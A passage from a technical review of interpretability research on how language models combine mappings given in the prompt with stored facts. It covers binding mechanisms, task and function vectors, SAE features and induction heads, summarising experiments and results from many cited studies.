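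All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention between two texts that arrange the same words differently.

- *Original:* Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- *Counterfactual:* Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers ran the model on the counterfactual text and copied the vector at the last position in a middle layer into the run on the original text. The model's answer then depends on which information it uses from that vector.

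| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The question is about the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the token "pie" | pie |
| None of them | The copied vector has no effect | tea |

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups of items in the text, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise for middle groups. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

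The copied vector might contain the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the counterfactual answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the original text. The model didn't answer *cod* when they copied the vector from the usual layer, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. So the vector first holds something that leads to a token in the text and gives no answer if that token is missing, and one layer later it holds the answer itself.

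Hoang and colleagues use "pointer" more broadly in their term "pointer-like feature". The positional signal fits their definition well, since "second pair" leads to *jam* in one text and *pie* in another. The reflexive pointer fits it less well because it is specific to one word. A feature that carried it might be active only when the answer was *pie*, and would then look value-like.

To check how much of the model's behaviour the three mechanisms explain together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

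$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\} .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate (2, 1 and 3 in the example above). The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The lexical term raises only the score of $i_L$, and the reflexive term only that of $i_R$.

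The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a measure that equals 1 for identical distributions. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. When the answer came first in its group, leaving out the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while leaving out the lexical term barely changed it.

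The 0.95 describes average behaviour, because each distribution the formula had to predict was a mean over 150 interventions. It also comes from one task in Gemma-2-2B, whereas the evidence that the three mechanisms coexist covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### A direction for "the second one"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors, which carry all three signals at once. If "second pair" is a signal that doesn't depend on the words, it should be possible to extract it from some texts and use it in others. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, did this with lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." For each list $C$, Zhou recorded the vector $h$ at the last position after a question about the first fact and after a question about the second, and averaged the difference over many lists:

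$$v^{1 \to 2} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[h(C, q_2) - h(C, q_1)\big] .$$

Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding $v^{1 \to 2}$ to the question about Petra should make the model answer *amaranth*, a word that wasn't used to make the vector. Across all changes from one fact to another, the method produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced it.

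The vector represents a fact's position in the prompt rather than a name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the state after a question about Carol resembled the usual state for a second fact in at least 96% of cases. After Zhou adjusted its length, a vector made from sentences with "eats" worked nearly as well for other verbs.

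This is the clearest example so far of an internal direction that acts as a pointer-like feature should, since the same direction selects different content in each prompt. However, it isn't an SAE feature, and the result is less clear-cut outside Qwen. In Gemma, the fact's place in the list explained only 29% of the variation between questions. The signal is also short-lived. In one Gemma test, adding the vector after block 22 gave the intended answer in 44% of cases, but adding it after block 23 never did. Around that depth, the state starts to carry the content of the answer, so an experimenter who looked for pointer-like features in a slightly later layer could find only value-like ones.

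When a text states several relations for each person, a count of facts is not enough to tell them apart. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B, the vector at each place name encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in a grid with a cell for each combination. Moving these vectors around the grid changed the predicted answers as expected, and disturbing them along the grid's directions lowered accuracy much more than disturbing them along random directions.

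The grid is located at the words that state the pairing. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) suggests that models reread the pairing from there when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot. Its prompts gave two entities different colours. At the token for one entity, its own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other entity's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. A lasting feature for "storpists are stopins" therefore seems unlikely. Features that help with the mapping are more likely to be active where the prompt states the rule and where the model must answer.

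### Copying still depends on training

A mechanism that matches and copies should work for any words. Niu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA models and on Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Four of their six tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so the models can't answer from memorized text. The table shows results for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model must do | Accuracy (%) |
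|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Continue a sequence of 10 random tokens as it continued before | 99.9 |
| Copying with gaps | The same, with 10 different filler tokens inside each occurrence | 70.7 |
| Word index | Copy the first, second, third or fourth token of a new sequence, as the examples do | 77.8, 22.4, 29.7, 90.1 |
| Word content | Give one of two labels, depending on which marker token appears | 99.4 alone, 66.9 among ten distractors |

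The other two tasks, translating common words and answering the question about countries that swap capitals, involve stored information. Translation improved gradually with model size and training, while accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated from one stage of training to the next.

Memorization alone can't explain the near-perfect literal copying, but the other rows are harder to reconcile with an exact procedure. A program that copied "the second token" would be as reliable as one that copied the fourth, but the model copied the second correctly less than a quarter of the time. The 66.9% accuracy is also not far above what guessing between the two labels would give. The dip for middle positions resembles the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists of pairs, but the tasks are too different to conclude that the cause is the same.

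Literal copying was also less accurate for rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from each token's number in the model's vocabulary, because common tokens tend to have low numbers and counting tokens in the training data would have taken too much compute. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The gap between common and rare tokens was largest when copying first appeared, about 1,000 steps into training, then shrank but never closed. It was similar across model sizes. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm, disagreeing with Olsson and colleagues' view that induction heads complete a pattern "regardless of what A and B are".

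The evidence that accuracy declines with rare tokens is convincing, but the argument that models don't use an algorithm is weaker. A copying circuit could apply the same rule to every token and still make more mistakes with rare ones if training had left their vectors less distinct. Frequency also may not be the only factor, because ordinary whole words did better than tokens from every range of vocabulary numbers, including the range with the most common tokens. The concept-level route that Feucht and colleagues describe might explain this, since it works for whole words but not for fragments.

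Even when a mapping exists only in the prompt, applying it depends on what the model learned about the tokens during training. The tokenizer probably splits an invented word such as "storpist" into several fragments, so a poor result could reflect unfamiliar fragments rather than a weakness in applying rules. A fair comparison with the Paris prompt would need tokens of similar frequency in both prompts. Training also shapes how models track position in a list. In Zhou's tests of OLMo-2-7B, early versions organized questions by the person named, while later versions organized them by the order of the facts.

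### Prompts that rearrange familiar words

The word "storpist" has no stored meaning that could interfere with the one given in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested what happens when a prompt gives a new role to words that already have a meaning. They placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words reached on a long walk across the grid, without mentioning the grid itself, and the model had to name a neighbour of the current word.

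Park and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors for each word in Llama-3.1-8B and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the prompt was long enough, the plot looked like the grid. Words that were neighbours in the prompt had moved close together, whatever their meanings. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by about layer 26, matching their positions in the prompt's ring.

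To measure the change, they added up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. This sum reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took the timing as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

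Arditi offers a simpler explanation. Each word in a walk is next to the previous one on the grid, so an induction head that copies what followed "apple" earlier always produces a valid neighbour. Ablating the 32 strongest induction heads in the same model cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while ablating 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid remained in the plot after Arditi ablated the induction heads, but disappeared after he ablated the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token.

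Those previous-token heads could produce the grid as a by-product. They add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi imitated this by giving each word a random vector $e_i$ and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j .$$

If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", its new vector contains half of each, and their new vectors contain some of "apple". This makes neighbours more alike, and one round of mixing was enough to make the grid appear. Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the text, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

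The grid may still contribute to the model's accuracy. When Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that best captured it, accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect, but this is a weak control because the grid directions contain much of what distinguishes the 16 words from one another, while three random directions among 4,096 contain almost none of it. Ransome also found that ablating previous-token heads and removing the grid together reduced accuracy more than doing either alone, so their effects overlap only partly.

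Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also conclude that copying and a representation of the structure operate in parallel. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found that the model represented both shapes at once, along separate directions. Adding the difference between the average grid state and the average ring state shifted predictions toward the grid. In late layers, inserting the last position's state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt transferred nearly all of the preference for grid neighbours. This second result is weaker evidence for a representation of the structure, because a late state may already contain the next word the model copied from the grid prompt.

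A model may represent the grid clearly but make little use of it in other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the grid in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, then tested whether the models could use it. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it on the grid. The models reached about 40% accuracy at best on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the learned structure largely "inert", meaning that it can be decoded from the model but doesn't help it respond. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids.

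### Do a word's stored features stay fixed?

An SAE's weights are fixed after training, so its directions can't change with the prompt. The prompt can change only which features are active on a word and how strongly. None of the experiments with grids and rings used SAE features, so they give only indirect evidence of how a prompt affects those features.

The most relevant result comes from a version of Park and colleagues' experiment that used the days of the week. Llama-3.1-8B represents the days as a ring in their usual order, and the prompt arranged them in a different ring. The usual ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new one appeared in the next two. So the prompt added a structure without erasing the stored one. The similarity between "apple" and "orange" as fruits could also survive in directions with less variation, which a plot of the top two directions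 can't show.

If Arditi's account is right, some of the information the prompt adds to a word is about other words. An SAE might then show features related to "bird" active at "apple", alongside features for apples. Both would stand for fixed content, even though only the prompt connects them. Ransome found that the grid's directions were similar across prompts only when each word kept its place, and barely aligned when the same words were in new places. A single SAE feature is therefore unlikely to stand for something like "top left corner" in every such prompt. But Zhou's direction for "the second fact" carries over to new words, so some prompt-defined structure is reusable and some depends on the particular words.

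With enough text in the prompt, the model followed the new order of the days even though the usual order still dominated its representation of them. So a feature for Monday's usual place in the week could be strongly active yet have little influence on the answer. An experimenter couldn't tell from the feature's activity alone which order the model was using, and would have to remove the feature and see whether the prediction changed.

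## What happens in tasks that need both the prompt and stored facts?

Given "France → Paris, Japan →", a model should answer *Tokyo*. "Japan" alone could equally lead to *yen* or *Asia*, so the model has to get the relation, country to capital, from the France example and the answer from its weights. The same is true when a prompt lists English words with their German translations and ends with "apple".

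Many tasks in research on in-context learning need both the prompt and stored facts, including finding opposites, changing verb forms and translating single words. If a model selects the relation separately from finding the answer, researchers should be able to take the selection out of one prompt and use it in another.

### Moving a task between prompts

Two groups did this in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with *Yellow*. They proposed that the model $T$ first compresses the examples $S$ into a single task vector $\theta$, then applies it to the query $x$:

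$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S) .$$

This holds only if $\theta$ does not depend on the query and the second step does not use the examples again. The procedure enforces both conditions.

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the vector at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" without any examples, and overwrite the arrow's vector at layer $L$ with $\theta$.

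Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by trying different layers on separate data, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. Across 18 tasks and seven open models, the procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or $\theta$, accuracy was 10–20%.

They also inserted the vector for one task while the prompt still contained examples of another. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalization task, LLaMA 7B capitalized the letter 77% of the time. The model evidently relied more on the vector than on the examples, even though it could still attend to them.

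One of the 18 tasks was naming a country's capital. A vector taken from a prompt with a different query can't contain the answer to the new query, so later layers must retrieve an answer such as *Tokyo*. But the vector does contain more than the relation. When Hendel and colleagues converted the capitals vector into word scores, the top words included *Paris*, *Madrid* and *London* as well as *capital* and *cities*.

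Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. For each head $a$, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{a}^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer showed a consistent task. In a run on this prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

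$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y] .$$

The *function vector* is the sum of $\bar{a}^t$ over the heads with the largest average effects (ten heads in GPT-J). These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. On six tasks, adding the vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model could answer after ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had far less effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

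The vector also works in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of the word in 55.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% without it.

How much can one such vector hold? Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it acts as a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified linear model that they analyse, one blended pair $(x_{\text{tv}}, y_{\text{tv}})$ gives the prediction

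$$\hat{y} \propto y_{\text{tv}}\,\big(x_{\text{tv}}^{\top} x\big) .$$

The bracket is a single number, so the prediction for every query $x$ is a multiple of the same vector $y_{\text{tv}}$. Real language models have non-linear layers and can do more than this, but Dong and colleagues found that task vectors still failed in them on a set of one-to-one mappings that no predictor of this form can solve.

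This limit probably matters more for mappings given only in the prompt than for mixed tasks. A vector for *capital of* doesn't need to contain the pairs of countries and capitals, because the weights already store them. If a prompt pairs ten invented words with ten unrelated labels, the vector would have to contain the pairs as well. So even though task vectors work on mixed tasks, models may handle invented mappings differently.

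### The features inside a task vector

If a task vector selects an operation, an SAE might break the vector into features that represent that operation. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this in Gemma-1 2B. Their 23 tasks cover facts (such as capitals and professions), word forms, opposites and translation. Only three tasks, in which the model gives the first, second or last element of a list, have their answers in the prompt.

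The task vector for each task was the average of the residual stream at the arrows in layer 12 over many prompts. When this vector was passed through an SAE, more than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction was less effective than the original vector at making the model do the task. This is partly because SAEs are trained on single residual-stream vectors, and an average of many doesn't resemble any one of them. Choosing a small set of features to reconstruct the vector as closely as possible didn't work either.

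Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore changed the goal from reconstructing the vector to reproducing its effect. Their *task vector cleaning* algorithm starts with the SAE's activations $\theta$ for the task vector (not the $\theta$ of Hendel and colleagues, which is the vector itself). At each step it does the following:

1. Decode $\theta$ into a vector $v_\theta$.
2. Add $v_\theta$ at the arrow in a batch of prompts that contain no examples.
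3. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model gives the right answers a high probability, and the second removes features that don't help. The algorithm trained on 24 word pairs and took about 40 seconds per task. It removed about 70% of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect. It also worked on Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models.

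The loss has no reconstruction term, so the surviving features are those that make the model perform the task when added. They may not be the ones that matter most in a normal run. Learned masks on RAVEL have a similar weakness, but Kharlapenko and colleagues also have evidence from where the features are active.

They describe two kinds of features. *Task-execution features* are active just before the model must complete a task, and *task-detection features* are active where the text has just completed one. In "hot and cold", an execution feature for opposites is active on "and", just before the opposite appears, and a detection feature for opposites is active on "cold". The table shows how each kind's total activation in the few-shot prompts is divided among the tokens.

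| Token in the prompt | Detection features (%) | Execution features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input of a pair ("France") | 3.22 | 3.2 |
| Arrow | 0.0 | 89.80 |
| Output of a pair ("Paris") | 96.76 | 6.46 |
| Line break | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Part of this contrast comes from the method, which searched for execution features at arrows and for detection features at outputs. The examples from ordinary text are better evidence, since the search didn't use them.

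Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the execution features one at a time by adding each one at the arrow in prompts without examples. Most features improved one task and left unrelated tasks nearly unchanged, though the translation tasks shared features. The published heatmap looks somewhat cleaner than the raw data because the researchers set weak effects to zero and omitted features that never had a strong effect.

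Subtracting features from prompts that did contain examples gave less clear results than adding features. It also impaired other tasks, and subtracting features with no obvious connection to any task had substantial effects too. These results matter more than the success of adding features for deciding whether the machinery is separate, because a double dissociation depends on what happens when a part is missing.

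### From detection to execution

Detection features work best in layer 11 and execution features in layer 12, so detection features could activate execution features. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the strongest detection feature for each task, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the strongest execution features. The matching execution feature became substantially less active for most tasks. The two exceptions were naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form, where the connection was unusually weak.

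They also looked for the whole circuit behind each task. Each node was one feature at one type of token, so the same feature at an arrow and at an output counted as two. They scored a circuit $C$ by its *faithfulness*,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is its performance with only the circuit's nodes active, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its performance with none of them. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average of about 0.6. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, most other tasks suffered little. Related tasks, such as translation into different languages, were the main exceptions.

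With a faithfulness of 0.6, these circuits leave much of the model's behavior unexplained. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17, so they may miss much of the early enrichment of "Japan". They explain the model's selection of an operation better than its retrieval of the fact.

A feature may also track an operation without carrying it out. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, three to five SAE features correlated strongly with the task, but zeroing them barely lowered accuracy. The Gemma features differ because they do have causal effects, but an execution feature may still trigger the task rather than execute it.

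An execution feature for capitals represents an operation on stored knowledge, much like the "say a capital" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It should help produce *Tokyo* after one country and *Cairo* after another, so it isn't value-like in the way a feature for France is. It also isn't pointer-like in the way a copying feature is, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

Some execution features could have a simpler role. One is active before the names of cities and countries, and another before "-ing" forms. Such a feature might only raise the scores of a whole class of words, while other parts of the model select the specific word. It would then be closer to a value-like feature whose value is a category.

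Kharlapenko and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach assumes the model recognizes a task it already knows and doesn't learn a new one. Their method can't be expected to find an execution feature for "storpist to stopin", since that task wasn't in the training data.

### Which heads matter for which tasks?

Function vectors may matter less when the answer depends more on text in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared two groups of tasks in six models with roughly 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters: two transformers; two models from the Mamba family, which processes text without attention; and two hybrids. The first group had 17 datasets that mostly require stored knowledge, such as countries and their currencies. The second had 16 datasets that ask about a passage, such as whether a post is hateful.

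Wang and colleagues ranked heads with Todd and colleagues' method, then added the top heads' average outputs to prompts without examples. This helped mainly with the first group. In the second group, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and the intervention lowered performance in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The top-ranked heads for the two groups overlapped little, except in Mamba-1.4B.

The difference between the two groups doesn't show that stored facts and mappings given in the prompt use different heads. The second group consists of text classification, where the prompt supplies a passage but the model learned in training how to classify it, for example as hateful. No dataset in that group defines an arbitrary mapping. The first group isn't purely factual either, since it includes capitalizing words.

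The small overlap may also be partly due to noise. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's effect from 25 samples with one random seed, and influence was spread over more heads in the second group. When many heads have similar effects, small errors can change which ones rank highest.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used something closer to a mapping given only in the prompt. They consistently replaced each correct label in the examples with a wrong one, such as "non-hate" for hateful posts. Every model performed better with these examples, but in this experiment they measured only performance and didn't intervene on any heads.

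### Allowed answers and the right answer

A classification prompt with labelled film reviews shows the model which answers are allowed, such as *positive* and *negative*, and which reviews go with which answer. Identifying the allowed answers is called *task recognition*, and connecting each text to its label is called *task learning*. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialize in one or the other.

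Every word in the vocabulary has a direction that raises its logit. Let $w_y$ be that direction for label $y$, let $y^*$ be the correct label, and let $P$ project a vector onto the space that all the label directions span. A head with output $a$ then gets two scores:

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert_2, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert_2} .$$

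Suppose the directions for *positive* and *negative* are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and *positive* is the correct label. A head with output $(3, 3, 0.5)$ scores 4.2 for recognition but 0 for learning, because it raises both labels equally. A head with output $(1, -0.5, 2)$ scores only 1.1 for recognition but 1.3 for learning, because it raises *positive* and lowers *negative*.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama-3-8B on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% and the share of allowed labels fell by only about 10%.

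This is only half of a double dissociation. Damage to recognition must also reduce accuracy, because an answer outside the allowed labels is always wrong. To address this, Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left nothing to learn from. Ablating the learning heads then made almost no difference, but ablating the recognition heads still had an effect.

When the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens, such as 0 for *negative* and 1 for *positive*, ablating the recognition heads had little effect, while ablating the learning heads did about as much harm as before. So the same learning heads seem to help with both familiar and arbitrary labels. But the model must still use stored knowledge to judge whether a review is favourable, and only the last step, mapping that judgment to 0 or 1, is specific to the prompt.

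*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) makes the stronger claim that there is a double dissociation between a type of task, such as matching names to sports, and a particular pair, such as Tim and basketball. Copying the output of late feed-forward layers between prompts transferred the type fully, and copying the whole residual stream transferred the pair in 62% of cases. But Kim measured transfer of the type by the total probability of a category of words, and transfer of the pair by the single most likely word. The residual stream also contains the output of the feed-forward layers. These experiments therefore don't establish that one can change without the other.

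### What fine-tuning adds

A model could store the fact that the Parthenon is in Greece and still fail to complete "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to complete such prompts *contextual recall* and studies how it arises in small transformers trained on artificial data.

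The data had 256 subjects with eight types of attribute each. In the training sequences, 80 filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute, and the pattern of the filler indicated the type, much as "is located in" indicates a country. A two-layer model learned these facts well. When the prompt contained only pairs of subjects and attributes, with no filler, its accuracy was close to zero. The model had stored the facts but couldn't infer from the examples which type of attribute to give.

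Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on lists of pairs that covered half the subjects, and it learned to complete such lists for the other half too. Fine-tuning on sequences with one to five filler tokens, too few to indicate the type reliably, also worked. Since the fine-tuning data contained no facts about the held-out subjects, the model must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already had.

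After fine-tuning, the model's internal vectors clustered by attribute type, and more examples generally made the clusters clearer. Vasudeva and colleagues replaced the vector for one type with a mixture of the average vectors for that type and another. As the second type's share of the mixture grew, the model's output shifted toward that type of attribute for the same subject.

An even simpler model, with one layer of attention and no feed-forward layers, shows how the two sources can combine. One head raises every attribute of the requested type, and another lowers every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. For the Parthenon's country, the scores would be:

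| Candidate | Relation head (country) | Subject head (Parthenon) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gothic | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only *Greece* has the right type and the right subject. In the mathematical version of this model, fine-tuning leaves the subject head's stored associations unchanged and mainly alters the relation head, which shifts its attention from a token naming the relation to the attributes in the examples. The heads of a trained model behaved much as this construction predicts. But Vasudeva and colleagues note that a different random starting point can produce another mechanism, in which the subject head raises the subject's own attributes.

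Large language models can do contextual recall without this special training, probably because ordinary web text contains many lists and tables of pairs. The toy model therefore shows that a model can learn facts from some training data and learn to infer which fact to give from other data, but it doesn't show that large models learn these abilities in two stages.

### Two steps or one process?

Selecting the relation is largely separable from the stored facts. A vector made with one query also works for another, and in the toy models, fine-tuning can teach the selection without teaching new facts.

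The evidence for a strict sequence is weaker. Detection features lead to execution features, but both are part of the selection step. In the toy model, the relation head and the subject head operate in parallel in the same layer. Yang and colleagues found recognition heads in deeper layers than learning heads, which doesn't fit a simple order where the model recognizes the task before working out the answer.

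More plausibly, the example pair can already be shaping the selection of *capital* while early layers collect attributes at "Japan", and later layers combine the results at the arrow. Geva and colleagues describe ordinary recall in a similar way, except that words such as "the capital of" supply the relation.

If so, the model may complete "France → Paris, Japan →" and "The capital of Japan is" using mostly the same internal components. The execution features are active in ordinary text, and the function vector for opposites works in ordinary sentences, so neither seems to be specific to few-shot prompts. An experimenter could check this by removing the execution feature for capitals and testing both prompts. If the model failed on both, the feature would be involved in recalling capitals regardless of the prompt's format.

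## Do different layers and attention heads handle the two?

When a language model recalls a stored fact, feed-forward layers help to collect the attribute and attention heads extract it. Stored facts and mappings given in the prompt are therefore not strictly separated by layer type, although researchers often associate feed-forward layers with knowledge and attention layers with reasoning about the prompt. Each kind of layer could still matter more for one ability than for the other, and individual heads could specialize in stored facts or in mappings from the prompt.

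### A fixed association and a changing one

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a small transformer on a task that needs both sources. The model had two attention layers and two feed-forward layers, and it read sequences of 256 characters. One character, $q$, was the trigger. For each sequence, Chen and colleagues chose a random target character $\bar{y}$. After every $q$ came either the target or a generic token $\tau$:

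$$P(\bar{y} \mid q) = 1 - \alpha, \qquad P(\tau \mid q) = \alpha .$$

The sequence ended with another $q$, and the model had to predict the next token. The generic token was the same in every sequence, so the model could store "$\tau$ follows $q$" in its weights. The target changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find what followed $q$ earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does.

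After training with $\alpha = 0.5$, the full model assigned $\tau$ a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for this data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model assigned the target a probability of about 0.98. That layer had evidently stored the fixed association, and the model could use the prompt without it.

The model also learned the fixed association first. To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of $\tau$ minus the highest logit of any other token. After one step on $m$ sequences of length $T$, with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the two layers contribute roughly

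$$\Delta_{\text{ff}} = \eta_f \left[\alpha \pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log N}{m}}\right)\right], \qquad \Delta_{\text{attn}} = \eta_v \left[\frac{\alpha}{N} \pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\tfrac{1}{TN} + \tfrac{1}{N^2}\Big)\tfrac{\log N}{m}} + \tfrac{\log N}{m}\right)\right],$$

where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are learning rates and the $\pm$ terms are noise from the random choice of sequences. The feed-forward signal is $\alpha$, while the attention signal is $N$ times smaller. A few sequences are enough for the feed-forward signal to exceed its noise, but attention needs a number that grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary.

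The difference comes from each layer's input. At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger, so every sequence strengthens the same association. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole sequence, so the trigger is only a small part of its input. Once the feed-forward layer predicts $\tau$, further training shifts attention toward places where the target followed the trigger and away from places where $\tau$ followed it.

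The architecture does not require this division. Chen and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward layers, and its attention weights stored both the association and the mechanism for using the prompt, in different subspaces.

### Is a fixed association a stored fact?

Chen and colleagues then tested Pythia-1B with LASER, which replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. They applied it to feed-forward weights and compared the probability of the right answer with that of "the", which often follows words such as "to" and "in".

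| Prompt | Answer | Source of the answer | Ratio to "the", full model | Ratio to "the", after LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Prompt | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| "Madrid is located in" | Spain | Weights | 0.16 | 11.3 |

In the Madrid prompt, the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300.

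Trimming feed-forward weights helped the model both recall a fact and copy a name. The trimmed parts apparently stored the tendency to write "the" after "in", while the link from Madrid to Spain survived. Chen and colleagues count factual recall as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine a subject and a relation from different places in the prompt. They therefore separate common word sequences from everything that requires attention. The Paris and storpist prompts would both belong to the second group.

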